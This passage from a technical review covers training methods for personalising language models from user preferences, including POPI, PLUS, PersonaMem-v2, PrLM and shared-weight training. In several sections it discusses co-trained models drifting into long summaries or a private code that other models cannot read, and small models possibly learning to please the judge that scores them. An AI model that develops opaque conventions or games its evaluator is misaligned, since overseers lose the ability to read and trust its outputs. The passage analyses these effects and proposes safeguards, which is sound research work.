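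The figure of nine times would then understate the growth, since the model might have continued well past 2,048 tokens. A limit could also have made the problem harder to correct. Once every summary in a GRPO group reaches the limit, the group contains no shorter summary for training to reinforce, even if one would have done better.

Chen and colleagues argue that the growth occurs because co-adaptation removes the pressure to compress. Long, loosely relevant text can worsen a frozen generator's output, which lowers the reward. A generator that trains on such text can learn to find the useful parts, and brevity then no longer raises the inference role's reward.

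#### A private code or just too much text?

The 17% win rate alone doesn't show that the two models had developed a private convention, because the one-billion-parameter generator seems to perform poorly with long summaries in general. In POPI's transfer tests, it won only 18.8% of comparisons when it was given ordinary summaries from an untrained three-billion-parameter model. Those summaries averaged 536 tokens.

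The accuracy figures are better evidence. The co-trained generator reached 79.4%, so the long summaries must have contained much information about the users. The original generator reached only 57.8% with the same text. When Chen and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter generator on untrained summaries, it reached 61.6%. Training a generator on ordinary long summaries was therefore not enough to reach about 79%, even with a larger model. Alternation had added information to the summaries that the co-trained generator could use but the original mostly could not.

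That could have been a code or a long list of details copied from the user's choices. A three-billion-parameter generator trained on the raw choices reached 73.9%, so copied details can be quite useful to a generator trained to use them. A summary from the alternating run would probably show which it was, but the published examples do not include one.

Chen and colleagues report one alternating configuration on one dataset, ELIX, and do not give the number of rounds. Two-stage POPI already performs well on ELIX, so it was not the best dataset for detecting benefits from co-training. The loss of useful information in stage 1 appeared on AlignX, for which they report no alternating run. The experiment is good evidence that unconstrained alternation can damage transfer, but it does not show whether co-training could recover the information that stage 1 discards.

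### PLUS: a summariser and a reward model

In *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nam, Wan and colleagues (2026) present PLUS (Preference Learning Using Summarization), which trains a summariser and a reward model simultaneously. The reward model scores existing responses for a particular user but does not write any, so PLUS trains preference inference alongside response scoring rather than response generation. The paper reports that the summaries are also useful outside this training setup.

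The project page for *Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS)* describes the two connections between the models: the summariser learns from the reward model's predictions, and the reward model learns from the summariser's output. One pass through the loop works as follows:

1. The summariser reads what is known about a user, such as past conversations or choices, and writes a summary $z$.
2. The reward model reads the summary and scores both responses in one of the user's preference pairs. The difference between its scores gives a predicted probability for the user's choice.
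3. The reward model's parameters change to make the actual choice more probable, given the summary.
4. The summariser's parameters change to make summaries that lead to good predictions more likely.

For the last step, the 2025 version of the paper specifies Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning method that GRPO was developed from. PPO normally uses a learned critic, which has to adapt as the reward model changes.

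With a standard Bradley-Terry prediction in step 2, the objective has the same structure as POPI's, except that an explicit score replaces the shift in the generator's log-probabilities. PLUS has a stronger reason than POPI to train both models. POPI starts with a chat model that can already follow a written description of a user. A newly created reward model can't yet do this, so freezing that model at the start would give the summariser an almost meaningless reward.

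Nam and colleagues report that PLUS improved reward model accuracy by 11% to 77% over a standard Bradley-Terry model. The 77% must be a relative increase, such as from 50% to 88.5%, because an accuracy of 50% cannot rise by 77 percentage points. With new users and conversation topics, PLUS improved on the best competing technique for personalised reward models by 25%.

PLUS summaries also helped GPT-4o, which took no part in the training. Its answers with the summaries had a win rate of 72%, against 28% for its default answers. Simultaneous training can therefore produce summaries that models other than the co-trained one can use.

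This result is less comparable with POPI's than it looks. GPT-4o is far more capable than a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and may be able to use summaries that the smaller model can't. The default answers were also generated without any user information, so part of the advantage could come from having any reasonable summary. Testing GPT-4o with summaries from the untrained summariser would help show what the training contributed.

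These headline results also do not isolate the effect of updating both models at once. That would take a second run in which the reward model is first trained on ordinary summaries, then frozen while the summariser trains. If the frozen version had worse accuracy and transfer, this would show that letting the two models adapt to each other improves the results, whereas equal performance would mean that simultaneous training is only a convenience.

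### P-RLHF: a learned vector for each user

The two roles can also learn together without reinforcement learning if the information passed between them is a vector. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach in P-RLHF, where a small user model produces a vector for each user, called an embedding, and a language model takes it as input together with the prompt.

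The embedding has two parts. If the user has supplied a written description, the explicit part consists of the language model's ordinary input vectors for that text. The implicit part represents preferences that appear only in the user's choices. In one version, the implicit embedding for user $i$ is

$$e_i = e_0 + o_i,$$

where $e_0$ is the same for everyone and $o_i$ is a personal offset. The common part can capture preferences that most people have, such as a preference for factual answers.

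Li and colleagues train the user model and the language model together with a personalised version of DPO. No text is sampled between the two, so the gradient of the loss can backpropagate from the language model directly into the embedding $e_i$.

Li and colleagues tested the approach on two synthetic tasks and on conversations with 1,500 real users. They report that its responses matched individual preferences more closely than responses from models trained without personalisation or personalised through prompting.

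Like other learned vectors, the implicit embedding has the drawback of being a private convention from the start, whereas a text summary begins as plain language and can drift into one. POPI accepts noisier training in exchange for a summary that might be useful elsewhere, but unconstrained alternation can lose that advantage without reducing the noise.

The personal offset vectors also have a moving-target problem, because each one is updated directly only when its user's choices appear in the training data, while the language model changes with everyone's choices. If 1,500 users contributed equally, the language model would train on about 1,500 examples between two updates of any one user's offset. A later update to the language model could make all the stored offsets less accurate.

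P-RLHF gives new users the common embedding $e_0$, so the first answers they get are not personalised unless there is a written description. POPI's inference role can write a summary for a new user immediately, because it has learned a general way to turn choices into text.

### Language drift in earlier research

Researchers studying communication between artificial agents encountered this problem before current personalisation methods existed. They call it language drift. Two models that start with human language and train together on a task gradually change how they use that language, because the reward depends only on task success.

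In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), Lee, Cho and Kiela jointly trained two models, one that translated French into English and another that translated that English into German. They rewarded the models only for the final German. The German improved, but the English became a worse translation of the French. The English is like a preference summary because one model writes it and another uses it to produce the rewarded output.

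One constraint on the English used a language model's score to encourage ordinary, fluent sentences, and another used an image-matching task to encourage sentences that still described the right scene. Combining the two worked best. Fluency alone is not enough, because a grammatical sentence can still have the wrong meaning.

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) studies a game in which a speaker describes an image and a listener has to pick it out. One method samples descriptions from a pretrained model and uses the task reward only to choose among them. The descriptions stay close to human language because the reward cannot change the model that generates them, but the speaker and listener can still start using ordinary descriptions in unusual ways.

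Lu, Singhal and colleagues added a repeated learning cycle in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020). They copy a model already trained on human language, train the copy on the task, then train the original to imitate the copy's output. The updated original starts the next cycle. The short imitation phase tends to pass on regular patterns in the language and filter out some of the peculiarities picked up during task training.

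### Keeping summaries useful to other models

These experiments suggest several ways to constrain co-training for personalisation. Chen and colleagues propose constrained alternation as future work but do not test any version of it, so the evidence for most of these remedies comes from related tasks.

**A KL penalty on the summary** resembles the fluency constraint in the translation experiment, but it is somewhat stronger because the untrained reference model also reads the user's signals, so the penalty favours summaries that are plausible for that user. POPI's first stage already includes such a penalty. If the alternating run kept it unchanged, it was too weak to prevent the growth in length or the loss of transfer.

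A larger weight might work better, but it would also limit useful changes, such as correcting the untrained model's mistake about the child's preferred tone. Chen and colleagues report varying the weight only in two-stage training, and the best value for alternation could be quite different.

**A slow-moving generator.** Developers could score summaries with a running average of the generator's past weights instead of its latest ones:

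$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\bar\theta + (1 - \tau)\theta.$$

At $\tau = 0.99$, an old set of weights loses half its influence after about 69 updates. The reward would change more smoothly, and a convention that arose from a brief accident would be less likely to take hold. But a persistent convention would still enter the average eventually. POPI's experiments do not include this method.

**A fixed generator as a second judge.** A more direct approach is to average two rewards, one from the current generator and one from a frozen copy of the original:

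$$R(z) = (1 - w)\,R_{\theta_t}(z) + w\,R_{\theta_0}(z).$$

With $w = 0.5$, the opening-word code in the last row of the earlier table would have a combined loss of 0.375, because the original generator cannot decode it. A plain summary that led both generators to assign 90% probability to the right choice would have a loss of 0.105, so the code would no longer be the better solution.

BLUE mixes a changing score with a fixed one, which offers some indirect support, but its experiments did not isolate the fixed score's effect on drift. A fixed second judge would also bring back part of the limitation of two-stage training, and the weight $w$ controls this trade-off.

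Averaging the reward over several partner generators would discourage summaries that suit only one of them. With the pair-based loss, this takes fairly little compute because none of the generators has to write a response. The scores would need rescaling, since models can differ widely in how much a summary shifts their log-probabilities.

Using a variety of generators would not by itself guarantee plain language, because if they all train on the same summaries, they can learn the same code. At least one generator should therefore remain frozen, and another should be left out of training so that developers can test whether the summaries transfer to it.

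At the start of each round, developers could reset the generator to its original weights and retrain it on the latest summaries. A pretrained model should learn to use a plain description faster than an arbitrary code, so short retraining periods would favour summaries that are easy to understand. Resetting the inference role instead, and teaching it from selected summaries, would be closer to the method of Lu, Singhal and colleagues. Both versions take extra compute and can discard useful learning. POPI did not test either.

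A strict length limit would have stopped the summaries in POPI's alternating run from reaching 2,048 tokens, but it would not prevent private codes, since a short code fits within a limit more easily than a plain description does. If the limit were too tight, a code might become the most efficient way to identify a user.

Whatever constraint developers choose, they can run a transfer test after each round and keep the last version that passes. In POPI's alternating run, such a test would have revealed a drop of more than 35 points in win rate that barely showed up in the co-trained pair's results.

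## Systems in which the same weights infer and respond

POPI's alternating training kept separate weights for inferring the user's preferences and writing the answer. Several systems published since 2025 come closer to the strict case, in which one model does both. They differ in which text contains the inferred preferences and which part of the output is rewarded.

Testing whether joint training itself helps would require comparing one model trained in both roles with two copies of the same initial model, each trained in one role, using the same data, rewards and kind of inference text. None of the five papers describing these systems reports this comparison among its main results. They show that one model can learn both roles, but not whether it learns them better than two models would.

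### A memory that one model writes and reads

*PERSONAMEM-V2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) simulates 1,000 chatbot users who rarely state their preferences. Someone who asks for help with an email may mention in passing what they like to eat, and a later question tests whether the model's answer takes this into account. Each user has a conversation history of up to 32,000 tokens and at least 20 preferences on average. In the multiple-choice version of the questions, all four answers are reasonable but only one suits the user. In the open-ended version, three instances of GPT-5-Chat judge whether the model's answer reflects the preference.

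One of their two systems splits the history into chunks $C_1, \dots, C_T$ of up to 5,000 tokens. The model reads a chunk together with its current memory of the user, writes a new version of the memory, and moves on to the next chunk. When the question $q$ arrives, the model answers from the last version alone:

$$M_i = f_\theta(C_i, M_{i-1}), \qquad \hat{y} = f_\theta(M_T, q).$$

The same parameters $\theta$ appear in both formulas, so this is the strict case of shared weights. The final memory $M_T$ is the preference summary. It holds up to 2,048 tokens, and the model writes it in eight updates before receiving the question.

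Jiang and colleagues first fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-4B on example answers and then trained it with GRPO. Only the answer is scored for reward. The model runs the whole process eight times for each question, producing a series of memories and an answer each time. GRPO compares the eight rewards to calculate an advantage for each run. That advantage applies to all nine outputs in the run, the answer and the memory updates before it, so this is a broadcast reward. Each update is a separate training example, so no gradient passes from one memory to the next, and only the advantage connects an update to the answer.

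Suppose the second chunk reveals that a user is allergic to pollen, and the question asks for ideas for a spring weekend. The second update records the allergy, but the fifth drops it, and the answer recommends a flower meadow. Training then discourages all eight updates in that run, including the second, which was correct. If each of the six later updates has a 95% chance of keeping the allergy in the record, it survives to the end in 74% of runs. Training can still learn to record the allergy, because runs that do so produce better answers on average than runs that don't. The signal is noisier for facts from early in the history, because more updates could drop them.

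As with POPI's summaries, a single question tests only a small part of the memory. With 20 or more preferences per user, most of what the model writes there is therefore rewarded or penalized regardless of its quality.

| Model | Text about the user at answer time | Multiple choice | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | Full history | 45.6% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to reason over the history | Full history, up to 32,000 tokens | 53.8% | 56.0% |
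| Qwen3-4B, trained to keep a memory | Memory, up to 2,048 tokens | 55.2% | 60.7% |

Guessing would give 25% on the multiple-choice questions. The memory system's 1.4-point lead on them could be chance, even with a benchmark of 5,000 questions. Its lead on open questions is larger, but GPT-5-Chat both judged those answers and supplied the rewards for open questions in training, so both trained models may have partly learned which answers it scores highly. The comparison with GPT-5-Chat itself also favours the small models, because they were trained on 18,000 questions of the same kind.

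The memory is about one-sixteenth the length of the history, but it saves tokens only when the model answers. To build the memory, the model reads the whole history once, rereads the earlier memory at each update and writes up to 16,000 tokens. If every memory is full, this takes about 63,000 tokens, roughly twice the length of the history. The memory system therefore uses fewer tokens overall from the third question onward. After 100 questions, it has processed about one-twelfth as many tokens as a system that rereads the history every time.

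Jiang and colleagues trained on a mix of 80% multiple-choice and 20% open questions, and their ablation tested each kind alone. Compared with the mix, a full-history model trained only on multiple choice did 13.1% worse on open questions. One trained only on open questions did 18.2% worse on multiple choice and 3.7% worse on open questions, perhaps because the judges' scores are a less stable reward. These results are useful for choosing rewards, but both versions used one model to infer preferences and respond, so the ablation doesn't test the effect of sharing weights.

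### Reasoning afresh for each question

The system that reads the full history doesn't write a memory. It reads the history and the question together, reasons about them and then answers. The inference therefore depends on the prompt $x$ as well as the user signals $s$:

$$\underbrace{z \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}_{\text{one summary per user}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{z \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s, x)}_{\text{new reasoning per question}}$$

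When the model writes its reasoning for a single question, it can concentrate on what matters for that question. If the question is about thermostats, for example, the model can look for signs of technical knowledge and ignore the user's diet. A reusable summary has to cover both in case they matter later, but the system writes it only once, and the user can correct it before the system uses it.

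The reward also measures something different in each case. Reasoning that takes the question into account, unlike a summary written before the question arrives, can include a draft of the answer, so it may earn a higher reward by solving the problem better without understanding the user any better. A model that reasons for each question can also usually still see the original history when it answers, and so can ignore what it has just inferred, whereas the memory system's only information about the user is its summary.

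This way of training reasoning predates its use in personalisation. Wu and colleagues introduced Thought Preference Optimization in 2024 for general instruction following. One model writes a hidden thought and then a response, and a judge sees and rates only the responses. Preference training then makes the better-rated responses more likely, along with the thoughts that led to them, so a thought is reinforced only when its response is rated well.

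#### PrLM

*PrLM* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar arrangement, trained with GRPO. The system retrieves five items from a user's past writing, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model reasons about them before it writes. In one task, the model receives a new paper's abstract and some of the author's earlier abstracts and titles, infers what kind of title the author tends to choose, and proposes a title for the new paper. The other tasks are writing news headlines and paraphrasing tweets.

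Each complete output, reasoning included, receives one reward:

$$r = r_{\text{correct}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{think}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{personal}}.$$

The first term measures how many words and phrases the final text shares with what the user wrote, using three versions of the ROUGE score. The second checks only that the output contains a reasoning section. The third comes from a separate reward model, which Zhang and colleagues trained on 5,000 pairs of responses. In each pair, a language model answered the same query once with the user's profile and once without it, and the reward model learned to give the response written with the profile a higher score.

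This reward model takes the query and the response as input, but not the profile. If two people with opposite tastes sent the same query, a given response would get the same score for both. The model can learn what personalised text tends to look like, but it has no way to measure whether the text suits a particular person. This matters less in these tasks than it would in ordinary conversation, because a query such as the abstract of someone's own paper already contains clues about its author.

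Training improved the results, but most of the improvement on two of the three tasks doesn't depend on the profile. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores (single-word overlap, from 0 to 100) with and without a profile retrieved by BM25, a standard keyword search method.

| Task | Model | Without profile | With profile | Benefit of profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | Untrained | 1.3 | 8.9 | 7.6 |
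| News headlines | PrLM | 3.2 | 11.0 | 7.7 |
| Paper titles | Untrained | 25.2 | 31.1 | 5.9 |
| Paper titles | PrLM | 34.4 | 36.6 | 2.2 |
| Tweets | Untrained | 26.8 | 31.0 | 4.2 |
| Tweets | PrLM | 34.5 | 36.6 | 2.1 |

For paper titles, training added 9.2 points without a profile and 5.5 with one. The model became much better at writing titles in general, and the profile made less difference than before. Zhang and colleagues present the gains as a sign that the model makes better use of profiles. The results for headlines are compatible with this, since scores rose while the profile's benefit stayed about the same, but the results for the other two tasks suggest the opposite.

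When Zhang and colleagues removed the personalisation reward, ROUGE-1 fell from 12.0 to 11.0 on headlines, from 36.7 to 35.1 on paper titles and from 36.0 to 34.0 on tweets. The learned reward therefore helps somewhat. Testing the effect of joint training would require a different ablation that changes how the reasoning and the answer are trained, for instance by using a frozen copy of the model to write one of them.

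#### PR²

*Learning to Reason for Multi-Step Retrieval of Personal Context* (Amirizaniani, Salemi and Zamani, 2026) presents PR², in which the model also decides what to look up about the user. In one example, a user asks how many papers a postdoctoral researcher should expect to publish. The model reasons that the answer depends on the field and searches the user's past questions for it. One of them mentions finding jobs for mathematics PhDs, so the model infers that the user works in mathematics.

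The same weights generate the reasoning, the search queries and the answer. GRPO trains on the whole sequence, but the reward comes only from the final answer, which a larger language model scores against a list of things this user wanted covered. Unlike PrLM's personalisation reward, this score can therefore differ between users who ask the same question.

On LaMP-QA, a benchmark of personalised questions, PR² scored 0.481 out of 1 with a three-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.442 for PrLM. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.526 and 0.469. The same kind of judge supplied both the training reward and the test scores, so PR²'s lead might be smaller if human readers scored the answers.

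Amirizaniani and colleagues also generate an answer without any user information and subtract its score when they calculate the advantages, to teach the model to consult the profile only when doing so improves the answer. Without this step, the smaller model's score dropped to 0.439. It is unclear why the effect is so large, because the formula as written lowers every advantage in a group by the same amount and so doesn't change which of the group's answers training favours.

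### POPI's test of question-specific summaries

PrLM and PR² generate new reasoning for every question, but neither paper compares this with a reusable summary. Chen and colleagues make that comparison on ELIX, using a POPI variant in which the inference role also receives the upcoming question, but their system uses separate weights for inference and response.

| Result on ELIX | One summary per user | One summary per question |
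|---|---|---|
| Summary length (tokens) | 53 | 111 |
| Accuracy, frozen generator | 71.5% | 71.1% |
| Accuracy, trained generator | 80.1% | 81.7% |
| Win rate, frozen generator | 63.8% | 66.4% |
| Win rate, trained generator | 64.0% | 65.4% |
| Average win rate, eight other generators | 70.8% | 72.1% |

All the gains are small, and those for POPI's own generator are within the margins of error. The improvement with the other generators comes entirely from DeepSeek-R1, whose win rate rose from 71% to 82%. Without DeepSeek-R1, the two averages differ by less than 0.1 points.

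Access to the question did not help by itself. When an untrained inference role wrote the summaries for the frozen generator, giving that role the question lowered the win rate from 47% to 43%.

Chen and colleagues ran this ablation only on ELIX, where the question should matter little. A child wants a simple explanation whether the topic is thermostats, beaches or shadows, so one summary of the child's preferences works for every question. Roleplay would be a harder test because its personas are detailed, and a user's job may matter for one question and their family for the next.

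The PersonaMem-v2 results offer some support from a dataset with more varied preferences. A system using a memory written without access to the question did at least as well as one that reasoned over the full history with the question available. This comparison is less controlled because the systems also differ in how much text the model has to handle at once, and long histories may be hard for a four-billion-parameter model regardless of when it infers preferences.

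### When the inference text has its own target

The systems described so far score an inference by the answer that follows it. Developers can also score the inference text directly against a target, which provides a clearer training signal for the inference. However, training then rewards text that matches the target, whether or not it leads to better answers.

#### FSPO's user descriptions

Singh and colleagues take this approach in the variant of FSPO that writes a description of the user before answering. The model reads the user's past choices and generates several descriptions. The users are synthetic, so the true description is known, and in each pair of generated descriptions, the one closer to it in meaning is treated as preferred. A second set of pairs consists of responses to a held-out question. The method trains the same parameters on both kinds of pair with a preference loss.

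The response loss provides no signal about which description would have led to a better response. The two tasks influence each other mainly through the shared weights. The model still has the original choices in its prompt when it answers, so the description isn't its only source of information.

Adding the description step raised the win rate against the base model from 82.6% to 90.3% on Roleplay. On Reviews, with eight choices per user, it raised the win rate from 80.4% to 92.3% for the types of user seen in training, and from 73.6% to 84.6% for users with new combinations of tastes.

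The versions in these comparisons differ in several ways. The version with descriptions writes more text before it answers, and it learns from the true descriptions, which the simpler version never uses. A separate model trained to write the same descriptions might bring the same benefit. Real users have no true description attached to their data, so a developer training on that data would need another target.

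Singh and colleagues note that 90.3% almost matches the 90.9% reached by a model that reads the true description. But that was the base model without FSPO training, so a trained model that reads the true description could score higher than either.

#### Reflections in MultiSessionCollab

In *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB*, Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) study an assistant that helps the same user with a series of problems. Each simulated user has three preferences about how the assistant should behave, such as short answers or numbered steps. If a response violates one of them, the user complains and makes no progress on the problem until the assistant complies. After each session, the assistant writes a reflection that updates its notes on the user, and these notes become part of its instructions for the next session.

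GRPO trains only the reflections. A judge scores each one from 0 to 3 by comparing it with the messages in which the user complained and with a reference reflection. The reward also includes a term for correct formatting, but it does not depend on how well the assistant performs in the next session.

The trained model then acts as the assistant, so the weights that learned to write reflections also write the responses. The table shows averages over five sets of problems, with 20 sessions for each of 100 users. "Complaints" is the number of times per session that the user had to enforce a preference.

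| Model | Version | Problems solved | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | No notes | 36.2% | 2.67 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Notes, untrained | 35.2% | 2.62 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Notes, trained | 39.6% | 2.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No notes | 34.0% | 2.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Notes, untrained | 35.5% | 2.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Notes, trained | 36.8% | 1.85 |

Training helped both models, especially Qwen, whose untrained notes were almost useless. Some of the gain could come from imitation rather than reinforcement learning, because both models first had supervised training on reflections. It is also unclear how much of it comes from better notes, since training also changed the model that reads them. Giving the trained model's notes to the untrained model would separate these two effects.

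Mehri and colleagues also observed that training models to write reflections tended to make them worse at other tasks, including writing responses. To prevent this, they had to choose training settings carefully, such as a low learning rate and only 200 GRPO steps. They don't report how much worse the models got or compare the result with a separate model for reflections. Still, this is direct evidence that training shared weights for one role can harm performance in the other, even when the reward concerns only the first.

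The system also partly combines reusable notes with question-specific inference. The assistant always has the full notes, and at each turn a language model picks out the ones relevant to the conversation. In a separate study with 19 people, participants found an assistant with notes more personalised, but less so when their tasks ranged over writing, mathematics and coding. The notes may state a preference learned in one kind of task in a way that doesn't help with another.

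### The systems compared

In this table, "joint training" means updating one set of weights both to infer preferences and to respond. The last column lists what each paper's closest ablation varies instead of joint training.

| System | Same weights in both roles? | Inference text | Text written for | Tokens trained, and on what | Does an ablation isolate joint training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
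| PersonaMem-v2, memory | Yes | Memory of up to 2,048 tokens | Each user | All memory updates and the answer, on the answer's reward | No, only memory against full history |
| PersonaMem-v2, full history | Yes | Reasoning over the conversations | Each question | Reasoning and answer, on the answer's reward | No, only the mix of question types |
| PrLM | Yes | Reasoning over a retrieved profile | Each question | Reasoning and answer, on a reward for the answer plus a format check | No, only the personalisation reward |
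| PR² | Yes | Reasoning and search queries | Each question | The whole sequence, on the answer's reward | No, only the baseline without user information |
| FSPO with descriptions | Yes | Description of the user | Each user | Description and answer, each on its own preference loss | No, only the description step |
| MultiSessionCollab | Yes, but only reflections are a training target | Reflection that updates the notes | Each user | Reflection only, on a judge's score and a format check | No, only notes before and after training |

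## Unequal and conflicting updates under shared weights

When one set of weights both infers a user's preferences and writes the answers, each training step combines an update for each role. One update may be so large that the other has almost no effect. The two may also change the same parameters in opposite directions. Most of the evidence on these problems comes from mathematics, coding and search, where a program can check the final answer, and much less comes from training on preferences.

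### An early attempt with one network

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used human judgements to train a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to write summaries and story continuations. One model, the policy, wrote the text, and another, the reward model, predicted which text people would choose. Both started from the same pretrained weights, but attempts to combine them in one network failed because the two roles had very unequal amounts of data. The reward model had at most 60,000 human labels, while the policy trained on 2 million episodes, each a prompt and a generated text.

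Ziegler and colleagues trained the policy on about 33 episodes for every label. If a combined network used each label once, the policy's updates would dominate. If it repeated the labels to balance the updates, the reward model would probably overfit them. With separate networks, Ziegler and colleagues made only one pass through the labels to avoid overfitting. When they collected labels during training, they also restarted the reward model from the pretrained weights 19 times, which a combined network could not do without erasing what the policy had learned.

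This result is now mainly of historical interest. The model was tiny by current standards, and one of its roles was to score text rather than infer preferences. The imbalance is also milder in a system like POPI, which samples eight summaries for each preference pair. However, a generator trained with DPO still depends on a fixed set of pairs, while the inference role can always sample new summaries. If a developer kept training shared weights after the pairs ran out, the generator would have to reuse them or stop learning while inference training continued to change the weights.

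### Separate adapters and a shared adapter

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, provide a much larger and more recent comparison. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on mathematics and coding problems, using three ways of dividing the work:

- In the evaluation workflow, a generator proposes an answer and an evaluator accepts it or sends it back with a critique.
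- In the voting workflow, three generators answer independently, and an aggregator reads their solutions and gives the final answer.
- In the planning workflow, an orchestrator writes a plan, three workers attempt the problem, and a synthesiser writes the final answer.

Each combination of workflow, model size and task was trained twice, once with a single adapter for all roles and once with a separate adapter for each type of role, for a total of 36 runs. All runs used GRPO with a broadcast reward that depended only on whether the final answer was correct.

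The table shows each run's highest accuracy on mathematics within 300 training steps, with separate adapters first and the shared adapter second.

| Workflow | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 39.5% / 29.5% | 57.6% / 50.5% | 75.2% / 65.8% |
| Voting | 28.5% / 28.3% | 50.9% / 46.5% | 68.1% / 59.4% |
| Planning | 36.0% / 31.6% | 55.5% / 52.3% | 67.9% / 69.6% |

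Across both tasks, separate adapters peaked higher than the shared adapter in 16 of the 18 comparisons. Zeng and colleagues treat differences below about two points as ties. By that standard, separate adapters did better in 13 comparisons, the shared adapter did better in one, and four were ties. Most of the differences on code are small, however. Over the same number of training steps, separate adapters clearly lead on code only in the evaluation workflow at the two smaller sizes.

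Zeng and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so it is unclear how much the results would change with a different random seed. They also took the peaks from the same problems they used to report accuracy, which makes all the peaks slightly too high. The separate versions have more trainable parameters, since each of their adapters is the same size as the shared one.

The voting workflow is the closest of the three to personalisation, because one role writes text that another reads once before producing the final output. In both cases, one role writes much more than the other, but the short text comes last in voting and the short summary comes first in personalisation.

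### Why short outputs can dominate

Training in these runs has to combine the token losses from all outputs into one number. Zeng and colleagues average the loss over the tokens within each output, then average over outputs. Every output therefore has the same total weight, whether it is a one-line verdict or a long solution.

Suppose a model writes a 50-token summary and a 500-token response. If the two outputs are weighted equally, each gets half of the total weight, so each summary token has ten times the weight of a response token. If all tokens are weighted equally, the summary gets 50/550, or about 9%, of the total weight.

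Nested sampling changes these shares because it produces more responses than summaries. The table shows the summary role's share of the total weight.

| Weighting | One summary, one response | Four summaries, 16 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Equal per output | 50% | 20% |
| Equal per token | 9% | 2.4% |
| Equal per role | 50% | 50% |

If a 50-token summary and a 500-token response each get half of the weight, the summary can still contribute more than half of the update. The gradients of different tokens point in different directions and partly cancel when training averages them, and they cancel more over 500 tokens than over 50. If the token gradients were similar in size and unrelated in direction, their average would shrink with the square root of the number of tokens. The summary's gradient would then be 3.2 times as large as the response's and would make up 76% of the sum of their sizes.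 With equal weight per token, it would make up 24%.

Zeng and colleagues measured this effect in the voting workflow. On mathematics with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the aggregator wrote 163 tokens on average and each generator wrote 2,241. The aggregator accounted for one call in four but produced 76% to 90% of the summed gradient size at the checkpoints they examined. On code, where the two roles wrote outputs of similar length (832 and 875 tokens), the aggregator's share was 15% to 33%, close to its share of the calls.

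The shared adapter's parameters moved about 27% further per training step than those of the faster-learning separate adapter, so small updates do not explain why the shared adapter learned slowly. Most of this movement served the aggregator, while the generators, which had to solve the problems, improved slowly.

The aggregator's share was just as large when the roles had separate adapters, at 78% to 89%, but its gradient then changed only its own adapter. Token averaging therefore creates the imbalance in both arrangements but slows the generators only when they share parameters with the aggregator.

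### Faster learning and a later decline

To test this explanation, Zeng and colleagues trained another shared adapter, multiplying each output's loss by the average output length for its role and scaling the weights to keep their average at 1. This moved most of the gradient back to the generators. The table shows the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics in the voting workflow at several points in training. The last column shows a variant of the separate adapters in which the generators' adapter takes fewer but larger steps.

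| Training step | Separate adapters | Shared adapter | Shared, reweighted by length | Separate, merged generator steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42.9% | 34.9% | 39.9% | 41.9% |
| 190 | 50.9% | 41.1% | 49.2% | 51.1% |
| 300 | 40.7% | 46.5% | 34.7% | 54.2% |
| 400 | Not measured | 48.6% | Not measured | 56.3% |

Reweighting made the shared adapter learn almost as fast as the separate ones. With reweighting, it took 136 steps to reach 90% of the gain that both shared versions achieved, compared with 281 steps without it. This supports the view that token averaging caused much of the delay. It was not the only cause, because reweighting closed only 56% of the early gap in accuracy between the solutions generated by the shared and separate generators.

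The reweighted adapter then lost 14.5 points in 110 steps. The separate adapters also declined after their peak, and by step 300 the ordinary shared adapter was 5.8 points ahead of them. A developer who compared only the models at step 300 would therefore prefer the shared adapter, even though the separate adapters had reached a higher peak. After another 100 steps, the shared adapter came within 2.3 points of that peak, so much of its disadvantage was that it learned more slowly.

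The decline seems to come from how often the generators' parameters change. Each optimiser step used 512 outputs. The three generators produced 1,536 outputs per training step, so their adapter took three optimiser steps for each one the aggregator's adapter took. During the decline, the generators' outputs became more random and more of them hit the length limit. When Zeng and colleagues merged the three steps into one, accuracy kept rising until it peaked at 60.9% at step 470.

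This last result makes it harder to compare shared and separate weights. The best separate version is 12 points better than the best shared one, but no shared version used both merged steps and reweighting, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain if both had equally good settings.

Nested sampling could cause the same problem in personalisation. If the generator produces four responses for every summary and batches contain a fixed number of outputs, a generator with its own adapter would take four optimiser steps for every one taken by the inference role. Developers can avoid this by making each role's batch size proportional to the number of outputs it produces.

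As one control, Zeng and colleagues trained an adapter to solve problems alone, then used it for every role in the voting workflow without further training. It reached 50.2%, almost the same as the separate adapters and 3.7 points better than the shared adapter trained in both roles. Only the evaluation workflow with separate adapters generally did better than this control. In that workflow, the evaluator learned to send back unfinished solutions, and the generator learned to complete them on the next attempt.

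Personalisation may have more to gain from joint training, because writing a useful summary is a different skill from answering a question. Still, training a shared model for only one role takes little compute, and comparing it with the jointly trained model would show whether training the other role adds anything.

### A pair-based loss can reverse the imbalance

These experiments used GRPO for every role. A shared-weight model trained on POPI's objective would use GRPO for the summary and DPO for the response, and the two methods treat length differently. Standard GRPO averages over an output's tokens. DPO uses the log-probability of the whole response, a sum over tokens, so longer responses can produce larger gradients.

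In a 50-token summary with an advantage of 1, each token has a weight of 0.02 after averaging. At the start of DPO training, each response token has a weight of $\beta/2$. This is 0.05 at $\beta = 0.1$, which is 2.5 times the weight of a summary token, and 0.005 at $\beta = 0.01$, which is a quarter of it.

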